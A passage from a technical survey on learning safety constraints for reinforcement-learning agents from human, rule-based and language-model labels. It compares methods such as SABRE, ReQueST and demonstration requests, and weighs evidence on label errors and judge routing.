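The policy has not taken any of the actions labelled in step 4, because it takes only actions already known to be safe. In the earlier example, the car drives up to the junction and takes the slow route, although the fast route is in fact safe. The labeller then says whether turning onto the fast route would have been acceptable. If so, policies in the next epoch can make the turn and reach the states beyond it. In the worst case each epoch settles only one more step, so the analysis uses as many epochs as an episode has steps.

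Asking about actions not taken would help even without SABRE's exploration. A car that passes the junction every day could get the missing label without leaving the slow route. RLSF and TraCeS cannot do this, since they label only what happened. But the labeller's job is harder without a recording of the outcome. Most passengers could say whether a turn is acceptable, but few would know whether braking at half force on a wet bend would have made the car skid. The method also needs a finite list of actions, so an engineer would have to split steering and braking into a limited number of settings.

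### A bound on the reward lost to caution

A learner restricted to actions known to be safe may miss better ones. Bennett and colleagues bound the loss. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $U(\mathcal D)$ be the highest probability, over all truly safe policies, of meeting the region of disagreement at least once in an episode. For any policy $\hat\pi$ known to be safe,

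$$\text{loss against the best safe policy}\ \le\ \text{loss against the best policy known to be safe}\ +\ H\,U(\mathcal D)$$

The proof modifies the best safe policy to switch to the fallback whenever it reaches a state in the region of disagreement. The modified policy is known to be safe. It behaves differently from the original only in episodes that reach this region, where it can lose at most $H$ per episode.

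With 100 steps per episode and a maximum possible reward of 100, caution lowers expected reward by at most 0.1 when $U=0.001$ and by at most 5 when $U=0.05$. When $U=1$, the bound is 100, the maximum possible reward, and is therefore uninformative.

$U$ covers every truly safe policy, including those the learner is not yet allowed to run. Labelling the current policy's own route therefore does little to reduce $U$ if other safe routes remain in doubt.

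A simpler approach pursues the task reward and asks for labels whenever it happens to reach a state in doubt. If the better route begins two streets away from where the car now drives, nothing in this approach leads the car there, and $U$ can stay high indefinitely. The number of labels is also hard to bound, because standard results in active learning assume that examples come from a fixed distribution, while a policy that is still learning may visit different states in every episode. SABRE keeps each exploring policy unchanged for a whole batch, so those results apply.

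### How many labels and episodes SABRE needs

If the final policy may lose at most $\epsilon$ in expected reward, with a failure probability of about $\delta$, the bounds are

$$\text{labels}=\tilde O\!\big(A\,H^2\,K\log\tfrac1\epsilon\log\tfrac1\delta\big),\qquad \text{episodes}=\tilde O\!\Big(\frac{H^4K}{\epsilon}\log\tfrac1\delta\Big)+\text{episodes for training}$$

$A$ is the number of actions. $K$ combines three measures of difficulty: how flexible the class of safety functions is, how slowly disagreement shrinks as labels accumulate, and how many policies it takes to cover the states safe policies can reach. $\tilde O$ omits constants and smaller factors, so the formulas show how the numbers grow but not how large they are.

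Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the explicit term for episodes by 100, but the number of labels only by 3. Doubling the episode length $H$ multiplies that term by 16 and the number of labels by 4. Training can require far more episodes. For problems with a finite number of states and a standard learning algorithm, the bound on total episodes grows with $H^8$, so doubling $H$ multiplies the bound by 256. SABRE saves the labeller's time by running many more episodes, which is worthwhile in a simulator but not on a real road.

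Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial problem with five steps and four actions. One path earned high rewards but revealed little about safety, while another earned low rewards and revealed more. In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, SABRE took no unsafe actions, requested labels for roughly 0.2% of the state–action pairs it encountered and ended with a nearly optimal policy. The researchers compared it only with a learner that ignored safety, not with the simpler approach of labelling whatever a reward-seeking policy visits, so the experiment doesn't show how much the directed exploration contributes.

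### What has to be true for SABRE to be safe

SABRE is guaranteed never to take an unsafe action if the true safety function is in the class $\mathcal F$ and the fallback is safe. Suppose the class contains only speed limits that are the same on all surfaces, but the true limit is lower on ice. After some labels on dry roads, every remaining candidate marks 50 km/h as safe everywhere. SABRE then drives onto the ice at 50 km/h without asking for a label, because the candidates agree. Bennett and colleagues call their reliance on these assumptions a major limitation.

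The labels must also be free of errors, because rejecting even one acceptable action removes the true function from the version space, and no later label can restore it.

A safe fallback is easy to find for a vacuum cleaner, but stopping a car on a motorway is dangerous, and the best option may be to hand control to an expert. Wachi and colleagues designed their own algorithm to work without a known safe policy for every state. Instead, they assume that safety follows a generalised linear model, in which a weighted sum of features determines the probability of a "safe" label.

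Checking for disagreement is practical only for simple classes of candidates. In the experiment, each candidate was a weighted sum of known features, so two linear programs could find the highest and lowest scores that any remaining candidate gives to an action. The action is in doubt if the highest score is positive and the lowest is negative. No comparably exact check exists for a large neural network. An ensemble can approximate the version space, but agreement among five networks does not prove that every network fitting the labels would agree.

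### ReQueST: labelling trajectories that nobody has driven

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid visiting dangerous places by simulating them. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a generative model from recorded trajectories. The model predicts which starting states are likely and which state follows each action, and so gives a probability $p_\phi(\tau)$ to any trajectory. The program then constructs a trajectory to show to the user:

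$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_\tau\ J(\tau)+\lambda\log p_\phi(\tau)$$

$J$ measures how useful a label would be, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. Suppose one candidate has a usefulness of 5 and a log-probability of −40, and a second has 3 and −10. With $\lambda=0$, the program shows the first. With $\lambda=0.1$, the totals are 1 and 2, so it shows the second, which is more realistic.

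In ReQueST, the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of classifiers learns from these labels. Each class has a fixed reward, so ReQueST learns a reward that penalizes unsafe steps instead of a separate constraint. Once the user is satisfied with the predicted rewards, a planner uses the learned reward in the real environment.

ReQueST constructs trajectories for four objectives, one at a time. The last column of the table describes the resulting queries in a car-racing game.

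| Trajectory sought | Error that a label can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement within the ensemble | A boundary between classes in the wrong place | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the estimator rates as good | The car follows the road and takes a bend |
| Lowest predicted reward | A wrong idea of what is unsafe | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
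| Greatest distance from labelled trajectories | Errors where labels are missing | The car stands still |

The second objective addresses the hard-shoulder case, which selection by uncertainty can miss. If the generative model can represent the hard shoulder, a search for the highest predicted reward would construct a drive along it, and the user would see that drive before any car had driven there.

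None of the four is well suited to finding the abandoned safe route. Minimising predicted reward produces the most extreme behaviour, such as driving straight off the road, and would rarely produce a route with a moderate, mistaken penalty. A learner with a separate cost estimator could search for such routes directly by maximising task reward among the trajectories that the estimator rejects. Reddy and colleagues did not try this.

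### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, the racing game and a navigation task. A program answered its queries using the true reward. In the navigation task, a point moves across a square towards a goal and must avoid a trap. It starts in the corner far from the trap during training and in the corner near the trap during the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its policy never entered the trap. Two baselines could query only trajectories from the training environment, which rarely came near the trap. They recognised no unsafe states, and their policies failed 75% of the time.

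This is clear evidence that labels from outside the policy's usual range can matter a great deal, but weak evidence for simulation. Each query in this task was a single jump from the starting corner to any point on the map, with $\lambda=0$, and the researchers had written the rules of movement into the program by hand. So the method could in effect request a safety label for any point on the map.

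In the training environment, the same ReQueST reward models did no better than the baselines, and in some cases did worse. Labels on trajectories close to the policy's own behaviour are more useful while conditions stay the same, which fits what Hu and colleagues found for rewards.

To isolate the effect of choosing trajectories, ReQueST was also compared with a baseline that drew them at random from the same generative model. The baseline learned more slowly than ReQueST on digits and navigation and did clearly worse in the racing game. Removing ReQueST's objectives one at a time showed that their value depends on the task. Disagreement mattered most in navigation, where its queries clustered around the edges of the goal and the trap. In the racing game, removing the search for low predicted reward hurt most, because unsafe states were otherwise rare in the data. Novelty helped early on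 with the digits but hurt later. All these results come from three runs.

The best value of $\lambda$ also varied between tasks. Navigation needed $\lambda=0$, but in the racing game the best results came from queries that followed the learned dynamics exactly. Even with a high $\lambda$, the basic formula produced incomprehensible trajectories in that game, so the researchers added restrictions, such as starting each query from a real recorded state.

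### ReQueST with people and a 3D environment

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. In its environment, the learner sees through a first-person camera and collects up to three apples. In one version the learner can fall off the edge of the arena, and in the other it must not touch two blocks whose distance apart determines its reward signal.

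Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the environment while trying to stay safe. The researchers used the resulting 15,000 recordings to train a simulator that predicts future camera images. Contractors then spent ten hours watching simulated clips and rating each moment by drawing a curve. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The program generated the other 200 to have high or low predicted reward, and the researchers did not use the objectives based on disagreement and novelty.

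In the version with the cliff edge, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, which needed over 900 falls even in the best case. Every fall during ReQueST's training was a contractor's mistake. Repeating the whole procedure without the recordings that contained mistakes did not significantly change the final policy's safety. The simulator did not need examples of falling, because contractors could give low ratings to clips in which the camera only came close to the edge.

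However, the policy collected only two apples on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning collected all three. With simple labels (good, neutral or unsafe) instead of curves, it barely collected one. The researchers thought this was because only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. Constraint learning could have the same problem, since it also relies on coarse labels and may have few examples of the event that matters.

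Most of the remaining problems came from the simulator. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long simulations sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. The simulator had only 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so these faults are little evidence of what a newer one could do. A more general problem is that the reward model's accuracy on held-out clips was a poor predictor of the policy's performance, partly because the constructed clips did not represent the states the policy later visited. Rahtz and colleagues therefore chose the reward model's settings by testing policies in the real environment. They point out that this would not be an option where a bad policy could do harm.

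ReQueST also works best when danger is visible in advance. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper, so there is no near miss for a person to label. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording similar accidents with plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator would generalise.

The user can also steer the simulation. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), the user drives inside the learned simulator to create all the informative trajectories at once, then compares them and gives safety reasons for the preferences. This avoids ReQueST's repeated cycle of queries and retraining. A user who knew about the fast route could drive it, but would have to guess which mistakes the estimator is making.

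### Requesting demonstrations between chosen points

In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2026) collect demonstrations instead of judgments. Their method picks a start and a goal, and a demonstrator travels between them while respecting a constraint. The learner does not know the constraint and never needs to see it violated.

Safe demonstrations normally don't show how close to the limit one may go. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the demonstrator takes a path that no small, safe change would shorten. Suppose the start and goal are 10 metres apart, with a round obstacle of radius 3 metres midway between them. The shortest safe path is about 11.9 metres long and follows the edge of the obstacle for 3.9 metres. The learner knows that the demonstrator wants a short path, so where the path bends and the known constraints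 don't explain why, it must be touching the unknown constraint. The direction of the bend also shows which side is forbidden. If the start and goal both move 4 metres to the side, the straight line between them misses the obstacle and the demonstration adds no boundary points.

The learner fits a Gaussian process to the contact points. This is a probability distribution over functions, here over a function $g$ that is positive inside the obstacle and zero on its edge. Its variance at a point has the same form as the score $u$ of Keller and colleagues, low near the data and high far from them. Each round then has four steps:

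1. Draw several plausible versions of $g$ from the distribution.
2. On the edge of each version, find the point where the variance is highest.
3. Choose a start and a goal such that the shortest path between them should press against the edge at that point. The method tries one pair that suits an edge bulging outwards and one that suits an edge curving inwards, since it does not know the true shape.
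4. Obtain the demonstrations, extract the contact points and refit.

Qiu and colleagues compared this with random starts and goals. The table gives the share of test points that each method misclassified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated system | Random starts and goals | Chosen starts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 2.1% | 0.04% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 0.9% | 0% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 5.1% | 0.4% |
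| Quadcopter | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Point mass in three dimensions | 2.8% | 0.9% |

Choosing the endpoints reduced the errors in every case, mostly near the edges of the obstacles, where a constraint estimator's accuracy matters most. The gain was smaller on some simpler tasks. For a point mass in two dimensions, for example, the error was 2.4% instead of 3.1%. Qiu and colleagues also report better results for a seven-jointed robot arm, both simulated and real, but they give pictures rather than accuracy figures because the space of arm positions is hard to sample. They do not report how much any of the results vary between runs.

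The test conditions were favourable because all the demonstrations minimised the distance travelled, as the learner assumed. A person who leaves a metre of clearance would violate this assumption, and the learner could place the edge of the unsafe region a metre too far out. This would overestimate the cost, and such errors tend to persist. The method can also request a demonstration from an unsafe starting point, so a human demonstrator would have to be free to refuse. In the experiments, most endpoints needed only a 55% predicted probability of being safe, and some only 30%.

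Even without the assumption about short paths, a requested demonstration is still an accepted trajectory, which may be enough. In the earlier RLSF example, two accepted drives on the fast route would have removed the route's mistaken cost. An engineer could get both drives by asking a competent driver to start just past the junction.

### Danger, realism and dependence on a model

| | SABRE | ReQueST | Chosen starts and goals |
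|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the real environment | Actions known to be safe | Initial exploration, random or by people | Demonstrations by someone who respects the constraint |
| What a person provides | Judgments of untried actions in real states | Judgments of simulated behaviour | The demonstrations themselves |
| What must be correct | The class of safety functions and the fallback | The simulator | The demonstrator's objective and the dynamics |

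SABRE offers the strongest protection while collecting data, but it fails without warning if the assumed class of functions is wrong. ReQueST moves the danger to the initial exploration, where Reddy and colleagues used random actions. A car could not act randomly on a road, but it could learn from recordings of ordinary human driving. One simulator can then serve many tasks, so the risk of accidents during exploration need not be taken again for each task. When the learner requests demonstrations, the demonstrator takes the risk and must know the constraint well enough to work close to it.

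Unrealistic queries matter most for ReQueST. If its simulator shows a car holding the road on a bend where a real one would slide, a user who judges the video correctly will still label an unsafe turn as safe. SABRE and requested demonstrations avoid this error because they use real states, but they are limited to states that a safe policy or a demonstrator can reach.

None of these methods can be relied on to discover a danger that its model leaves out. If nobody has recorded a drive on ice, ReQueST's simulator has no basis for predicting a skid. SABRE does not generate queries to test the effect of ice if none of its candidate functions use temperature. A Gaussian process whose only input is map position gives the same prediction for a bend in July and January. Someone has to suspect that ice matters and then collect data on it or include it in the model.

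All three also define safety one step at a time. SABRE labels single actions, ReQueST labels single transitions, and Qiu and colleagues learn a constraint on single states. A passenger who accepts four seconds outside the lane but not ten is judging a total, and so is a labeller who tolerates a cost of up to 25. These methods could represent such a rule only if the state included a running total, and an engineer can add one only after deciding what to count. When the cost is unknown, what to count is part of what the learner is supposed to infer from the labels.

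## Human and automated labellers

Most of the calculations so far assumed that every label is correct, but real labellers make mistakes. Selecting trajectories by uncertainty can raise or lower the share of wrong labels in the training data, depending on which trajectories the labeller tends to mislabel.

Suppose a labeller misjudges 5% of rollouts, whether or not they contain a violation. A random sample of 100 from the earlier pool of 1,000 rollouts, which had 50 violations, has about five violations. The labeller rejects nearly all of them, but also rejects about five of the 95 acceptable rollouts, so half of the rejections are false. In the selected set, which has 40 violations, the labeller rightly rejects 38 rollouts and wrongly rejects three, so only 7% of the rejections are false.

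People make more mistakes on borderline cases. Suppose a labeller misjudges 2% of clear rollouts and 30% of borderline ones. If 10% of the pool is borderline, about 5% of the labels in a random sample are wrong. If selection raises the borderline share to 70%, the same labeller gets about 22% wrong.

### Hard cases and coin tosses

A borderline label can still be worth having. Suppose the probability that a passenger rejects a drive rises with its speed $v$:

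$$P(\text{reject})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k(v-v_0)\big)}$$

Here $v_0$ is the limit and $k$ measures how sharply the passenger distinguishes speeds. After $n$ labels at one speed, with $k$ known, the estimate of $v_0$ has a standard error of about $1/\big(k\sqrt{nP(1-P)}\big)$. This error is smallest at $P=0.5$, where the passenger is equally likely to give either answer. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its selection rule for preference queries on a similar intuition, that near-ties are the most informative pairs to ask about.

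The number of labels needed depends on $k$. With $k=0.5$, driving 2 km/h faster raises the probability of rejection from 50% to 73%, and about 16 labels at the limit are enough to estimate that limit with a standard error of 1 km/h. With $k=0.1$, the same rise requires driving 10 km/h faster, and the same precision requires about 400 labels.

A hard case is most useful to label when careful labellers would agree on the answer but the estimator cannot yet predict it. If careful labellers would split evenly, one label provides very little information. The estimator may predict 0.5 in both cases, but a second, independent label helps distinguish them. For example, two passengers would agree 82% of the time on a drive that 90% of passengers would reject, but only 50% of the time on one that half would reject. An engineer could have every tenth selected trajectory labelled twice. Agreement near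 50% would mean that the selection rule is mostly choosing trajectories on which labellers split evenly.

### What people answer on selected queries

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people answer preference queries about a simulated walking robot under two methods of choosing which pairs to show them. One method chose the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most. The other, also called CLARIFY, first filtered out many of the pairs that people would probably find hard to tell apart, then chose from the rest by disagreement. Each method had three runs of 100 labels.

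| | Disagreement alone | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Queries on which people stated a preference | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 66.7% | 87.1% |
| Average return of the trained policy | 266 | 421 |

Choosing queries by disagreement alone would yield about 36 correct answers and 18 wrong ones per 100 queries, compared with 55 and 8 for CLARIFY. The human test had no random queries for comparison. Choosing for clarity alone is not enough either. When Mu and colleagues chose only the pairs most likely to be clear, success rates on two simulated robot-arm tasks fell from 77.5% to 61.3% and from 68.0% to 48.6%, probably because the queries were too similar to each other.

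In the user study of *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by an older rule, volume removal. People found the information-gain questions easier, and could not tell the two options apart in several of the volume-removal questions. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), this can happen when a robot considers only its own uncertainty about the answer. It may then show two equally good options, and any candidate reward explains either answer equally well. Information gain is the mutual information described earlier, with a model of the person's mistakes included in each prediction.

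These studies usually measure accuracy as agreement with a simulator's reward, which does not always match what people want. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot movements, and in some comparisons most of them preferred the movement that the simulator scored lower, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. Those preferences would not be mistakes if the aim were to learn a person's own idea of acceptable behaviour.

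Zhou and Biyik tested their method and several others on preference labels from a crowd. No method did better with active selection than with random queries. Their method assumes a single labeller, and they leave extending it to several for later work.

### Mislabelled runs in TraCeS

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with deliberate labelling errors by flipping each prefix label with a fixed probability during both pretraining and later retraining. Each run used 1,000 labelled trajectories. The cost limit was 25, and the table gives average costs with standard deviations between runs in brackets.

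| Wrong labels | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 (4.7) | 18.0 (4.7) | 23.0 (4.0) | 21.4 (4.8) |
| 5% | 15.9 (7.8) | 33.9 (20.6) | 21.0 (4.0) | 17.8 (3.1) |
| 10% | 24.4 (14.1) | 27.3 (29.2) | 18.8 (8.4) | 11.7 (6.7) |
| 20% | 17.2 (18.9) | 49.0 (55.2) | 25.8 (15.0) | 27.4 (35.7) |

With 5% of labels wrong, TraCeS exceeded the cost limit by 36% on Hopper, and with 10% wrong, its reward on AntRun fell by 26%. These results do not fit the paper's claim that TraCeS is robust to error rates of up to 10%, with costs near or below the limit on all tasks and only slightly less reward. With 20% wrong, its cost exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks.

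With eight runs per setting, Hopper's average at 5% has a standard error of about 7, so the excess over 25 could be chance. The growth in its standard deviation, from 4.7 to 20.6, is much harder to explain by chance. An engineer who trains one policy needs that policy to be safe, so the spread matters as much as the average.

Low and colleagues expect wrong labels to make TraCeS more cautious, because noisier predictions widen the gap between the surrogate constraint and the original one. The lower costs on AntRun and CarRun at 10% fit this explanation, but Hopper's costs do not.

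Random flips are also a poor model of human mistakes. A 1,000-step run has 50 prefix labels, so at an error rate of 5%, about 92% of these runs contain at least one wrong label. Many of these errors are easy to detect, because a prefix cannot be acceptable if a shorter one from the same run was not. A person who overlooks a violation, however, will probably accept every later prefix too, so the labels do not contradict each other. The test used only CV selection, so it does not show whether wrong labels do more harm under selection than under random sampling.

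### Mistakes where the estimator is unsure

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) flipped the preferences on which the reward model was least certain, which are those that selection by uncertainty would choose to label. They compared the result with the same number of random flips. The learner used RIME, an algorithm that filters out labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average return with 30% of labels wrong was 182 for targeted errors and 473 for random ones. With 40% wrong, the returns were 2 and 309. The effect varied between tasks, and on a walking robot the targeted errors did less harm than random ones at every rate up to 30%.

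Dropping labels that disagree with the estimator is a risky way to clean a selected set. It works poorly on wrong labels for trajectories the estimator is unsure about, because the estimator makes no strong prediction for those labels to contradict. It would also tend to discard correct labels that reveal a confident mistake, such as rejections of drives on the hard shoulder.

In the same study, a small vision-language model judged pairs of images from a pole-balancing task and got 45.8% of them wrong, yet the resulting policy achieved a return of −201, compared with −2,237 after random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on similar images, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Similarly, if a constraint limits cost to 25, labelling a run with a cost of 26 as safe shifts the estimated limit only slightly, while labelling one with a cost of 200 as safe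 can teach the estimator to accept serious violations. The harm from an error therefore depends on how close the trajectory is to the true limit, and an estimator that has learned too little can wrongly place a distant trajectory near it.

### Sparser labels and a human labeller

Labelling fewer prefixes per run saves effort if the labeller has to judge each one separately. In TraCeS, increasing the spacing between labelled prefixes from 20 to 40 steps raised the average cost from 22.6 to 29.6 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and from 21.3 to 28.3 on HalfCheetah. With a spacing of 100 steps, the average cost was 28.0 on Walker2d and 22.6 on HalfCheetah. On Ant the cost fell slightly, so the effect depends on the task.

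With 5,000 runs, each labelled once at the end, the average cost was 16.6 on Ant and 6.2 on CarRun, but 26.6 on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah. The standard deviation on HalfCheetah was 51.6, so some of its policies were far over the limit.

With stop signals, a person may not have to choose between quick labels and detailed ones. In TraCeS, a labeller who marked the moment when a run becomes unacceptable would label every prefix in a single viewing, although people may stop a run too early.

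Low and colleagues also ran one study with human labels. HalfCheetah had to stay upright for 150 steps, and the annotator rejected any trajectory with a fall. The researchers switched off the task reward, so the policy learned only from the safety signal. Each method received 100 labelled trajectories in each of three training runs. The annotator then judged ten new rollouts per training run without knowing which method had produced them.

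| | TraCeS | RLSF | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts without a fall | 66.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 17.0 | 8.2 | 26.2 |

These percentages correspond to 20, 15 and 10 rollouts out of 30. A gap of five rollouts between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be due to chance with only three policies each. The study compares complete methods, so it provides no evidence about selection rules. Most people would also agree on whether a fall occurred, because it is obvious, but a close pass is less clear.

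Even so, the study is unusual in using human judgments at all. In most experiments on learned constraints, a program labels trajectories using the simulator's true cost. These labels are consistent even near the cost limit, where people are least reliable, so the experiments probably overstate how well any rule that favours borderline trajectories would work with human labellers.

### Rules, monitors and language models as labellers

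A simulator check is exact and takes almost no effort to run, but someone has to write the rule it applies. It is most useful when a program can recognise a bad outcome, such as a collision, but nobody can say how much each earlier step contributed to it. Because the check is exact, selection can concentrate on borderline trajectories without the risk of random labels.

A rule-based monitor on a real car repeats its mistakes. If it rejects every drive that spends more than three seconds outside the lane, it will always wrongly reject a careful four-second detour around a pothole. Labelling the same drive again gives the same answer, and collecting more labels from the monitor makes the estimator more confident in the wrong rule. Ensemble disagreement also falls, so these drives become less likely to be chosen for further labelling. A person should therefore check some of the monitor's decisions,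 including ones about which the estimator is certain.

Language-model judges can apply an instruction that is too vague for a monitor, such as "reject drives that would alarm a passenger". Their accuracy varies with the model and the task. In the study by Li, Kethireddy and Das, three versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, misjudged 45.8%, 7.0% and 0.8% of pairs in the pole-balancing task. In a robot football task they misjudged 46.3%, 35.6% and 29.6%. These models are now well behind the best available, so their error rates may not be typical of current judges. However, the goal sometimes almost hid the ball in the football task, a source of error that would affect any model that relies on the picture.

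### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

When a good judge is too slow or expensive to use every time, a cheaper estimator can handle the easy cases and pass the rest to the judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language-model training. The estimator, built on an eight-billion-parameter model and trained on about 6,800 labelled pairs, predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The judge is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

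For each pair, the estimator outputs a preference and an uncertainty

$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$$

where $\phi$ describes the pair, $\Sigma$ is large in directions that the training data rarely covered, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. If $u$ is below a cutoff, the program uses the estimator's preference. If it is above, the judge decides that one answer is better or that they are tied. The score is meant to capture only epistemic uncertainty, because a better judge cannot resolve a question on which people simply differ.

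On RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 difficult comparisons, sending uncertain pairs to the judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs:

| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Comparing methods by number of calls overstates the advantage of selecting uncertain pairs, because the judge takes longer on them. On a second benchmark, RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave an accuracy of 90.6%. Sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. The gain is therefore 1.5 percentage points for equal time, compared with 2.4 for equal calls.

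Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a language model. When about 18% of pairs went to the judge, the trained model won 29.8% of comparisons on one benchmark, against 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% without a judge. These gains are small, and results on one of the other benchmarks were mixed.

The same design could label trajectories for a constraint, with a person as the final judge. Unlike TraCeS, it uses the judge's answers directly in the policy update and does not retrain the estimator on them. Xu and colleagues suggest adding that retraining step.

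### When the judge and the estimator share a blind spot

Routing a case to the judge corrects an error only if the estimator is uncertain about the case and the judge gets it right. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the estimator alone was 95.8% accurate and the judge alone 95.5%, but routing 42.5% of all pairs by uncertainty raised accuracy to 98.3%, because the two often made mistakes on different pairs. On the safety questions, the same routing reached only 90.0%, while random routing reached 91.6%. The estimator was probably confident about some of the safety pairs it got wrong. The difference is small, though, and on RM-Bench's safety questions routing by uncertainty did better than random routing.

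In the earlier example of drives on ice, the estimator receives position and speed, and the judge is a language model that is given video in which the ice is invisible. The estimator accepts these drives with high confidence, so the judge never receives them. If the engineer lowers the cutoff enough to send them, the judge accepts them too. Retraining on those verdicts makes the estimator even more confident, and the engineer may mistake its agreement with the judge for evidence that both are correct.

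The check has to use information that the first judge lacks, such as readings from a wheel-slip sensor or the account of a passenger who was in the car, so a second judge watching the same video would not help. The check also has to include drives that the estimator confidently accepted. If 2% of those drives are actually unacceptable, a random audit of 150 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one such drive.

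### Crowds and changing standards

Several ordinary labellers can replace one expert if the program can tell which ones are reliable. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) simulated four labellers who judged an agent's actions correctly 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Their method estimates each labeller's reliability while it infers which actions are best.

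If a labeller is correct with probability $C$, independently of the others, each of their answers should have a weight of $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$. For these four trainers the weights are 2.20, 1.39, 0.41 and −0.85. The last weight is negative because that trainer is wrong 70% of the time, so reversing their answers gives useful information. Suppose the best trainer accepts an action, the other three reject it, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The total weight for acceptance is $2.20-1.39-0.41+0.85=1.25$, so the action is acceptable with a probability of about 78%.

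Erskine and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of blood glucose in type 1 diabetes, where the agent chose insulin doses and also received an ordinary reward. Asking about the most uncertain actions kept glucose in the target range for 54% to 89% of the training period, depending on the virtual patient. That was 5 to 8 percentage points more than asking about random actions.

Unlike real people, the simulated trainers were equally reliable on easy and hard questions. If an engineer sends the hardest cases to the best labeller, that labeller will appear less reliable. Measuring all labellers on the same random set of trajectories avoids this, but it cannot detect a mistake that they all make.

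A labeller can also become stricter or more lenient over time. Low and colleagues cite their runs with a threshold of 50 instead of 25 as evidence about changes in the limit, but the threshold stayed the same within each run, so those runs do not test this kind of drift.

To detect drift in a labeller's standards, an engineer can set aside some labelled trajectories near the limit and mix them back into the queue every few weeks. The rejection rate alone cannot show drift, because it also changes with the policy. Random inconsistency changes labels in both directions, while growing strictness mostly turns acceptances into rejections. If ten labels change and nine of them become rejections, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, only about 2% of the time. The engineer can then relabel the older borderline trajectories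 or give their labels less weight.

### Many cheap labels or a few accurate ones

The best labeller for a fixed budget depends on which trajectories the selection rule chooses. Suppose an engineer can pay for 600 minutes of labelling. The engineer could use a careful reviewer, who takes six minutes per drive, a quick reviewer, who takes one minute, or five quick reviewers who vote on each drive. If a labeller is wrong with probability $e$, and the drive was equally likely to be acceptable or not, a label provides $1-H(e)$ bits of information, where $H$ is the entropy defined earlier.

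| | Careful reviewer | Quick reviewer | Five quick votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives labelled | 100 | 600 | 120 |
| Wrong labels, ordinary drives | 2% | 20% | 6% |
| Total information, ordinary drives (bits) | 86 | 167 | 82 |
| Wrong labels, borderline drives | 10% | 40% | 32% |
| Total information, borderline drives (bits) | 53 | 17 | 12 |

For ordinary drives, the quick reviewer provides almost twice as much information as the careful one and covers six times as many situations, but for borderline drives, the careful reviewer provides three times as much information as the quick one. A rule that selects borderline drives therefore needs more accurate labellers than random sampling does. If quick reviewers label those drives, their wrong labels could outweigh the benefit of selection.

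The figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all the quick reviewers overlook the same danger, neither voting nor a larger sample will reveal it. The figures also assume that the estimator has no prior information about each drive. Later in training, it can already predict the labels of most ordinary drives, so labelling more of them adds less information, and it makes sense to move some of the budget from quick to careful reviewers.

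A program can also include a penalty for each label in its objective. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) penalises every query and has the learner ask for help only when learning stalls or gets worse. On a simple simulated grasping task, this rule, random querying and asking at every step all reached 100% success. The rule used half as many queries as asking at every step, and random querying used slightly fewer still. With the assumed penalty of 0.05 per query, asking at every step had the highest return after penalties, at 198, against 197 for random querying and 192 for the rule. The penalty was so small relative to the task reward that saving queries brought no benefit.
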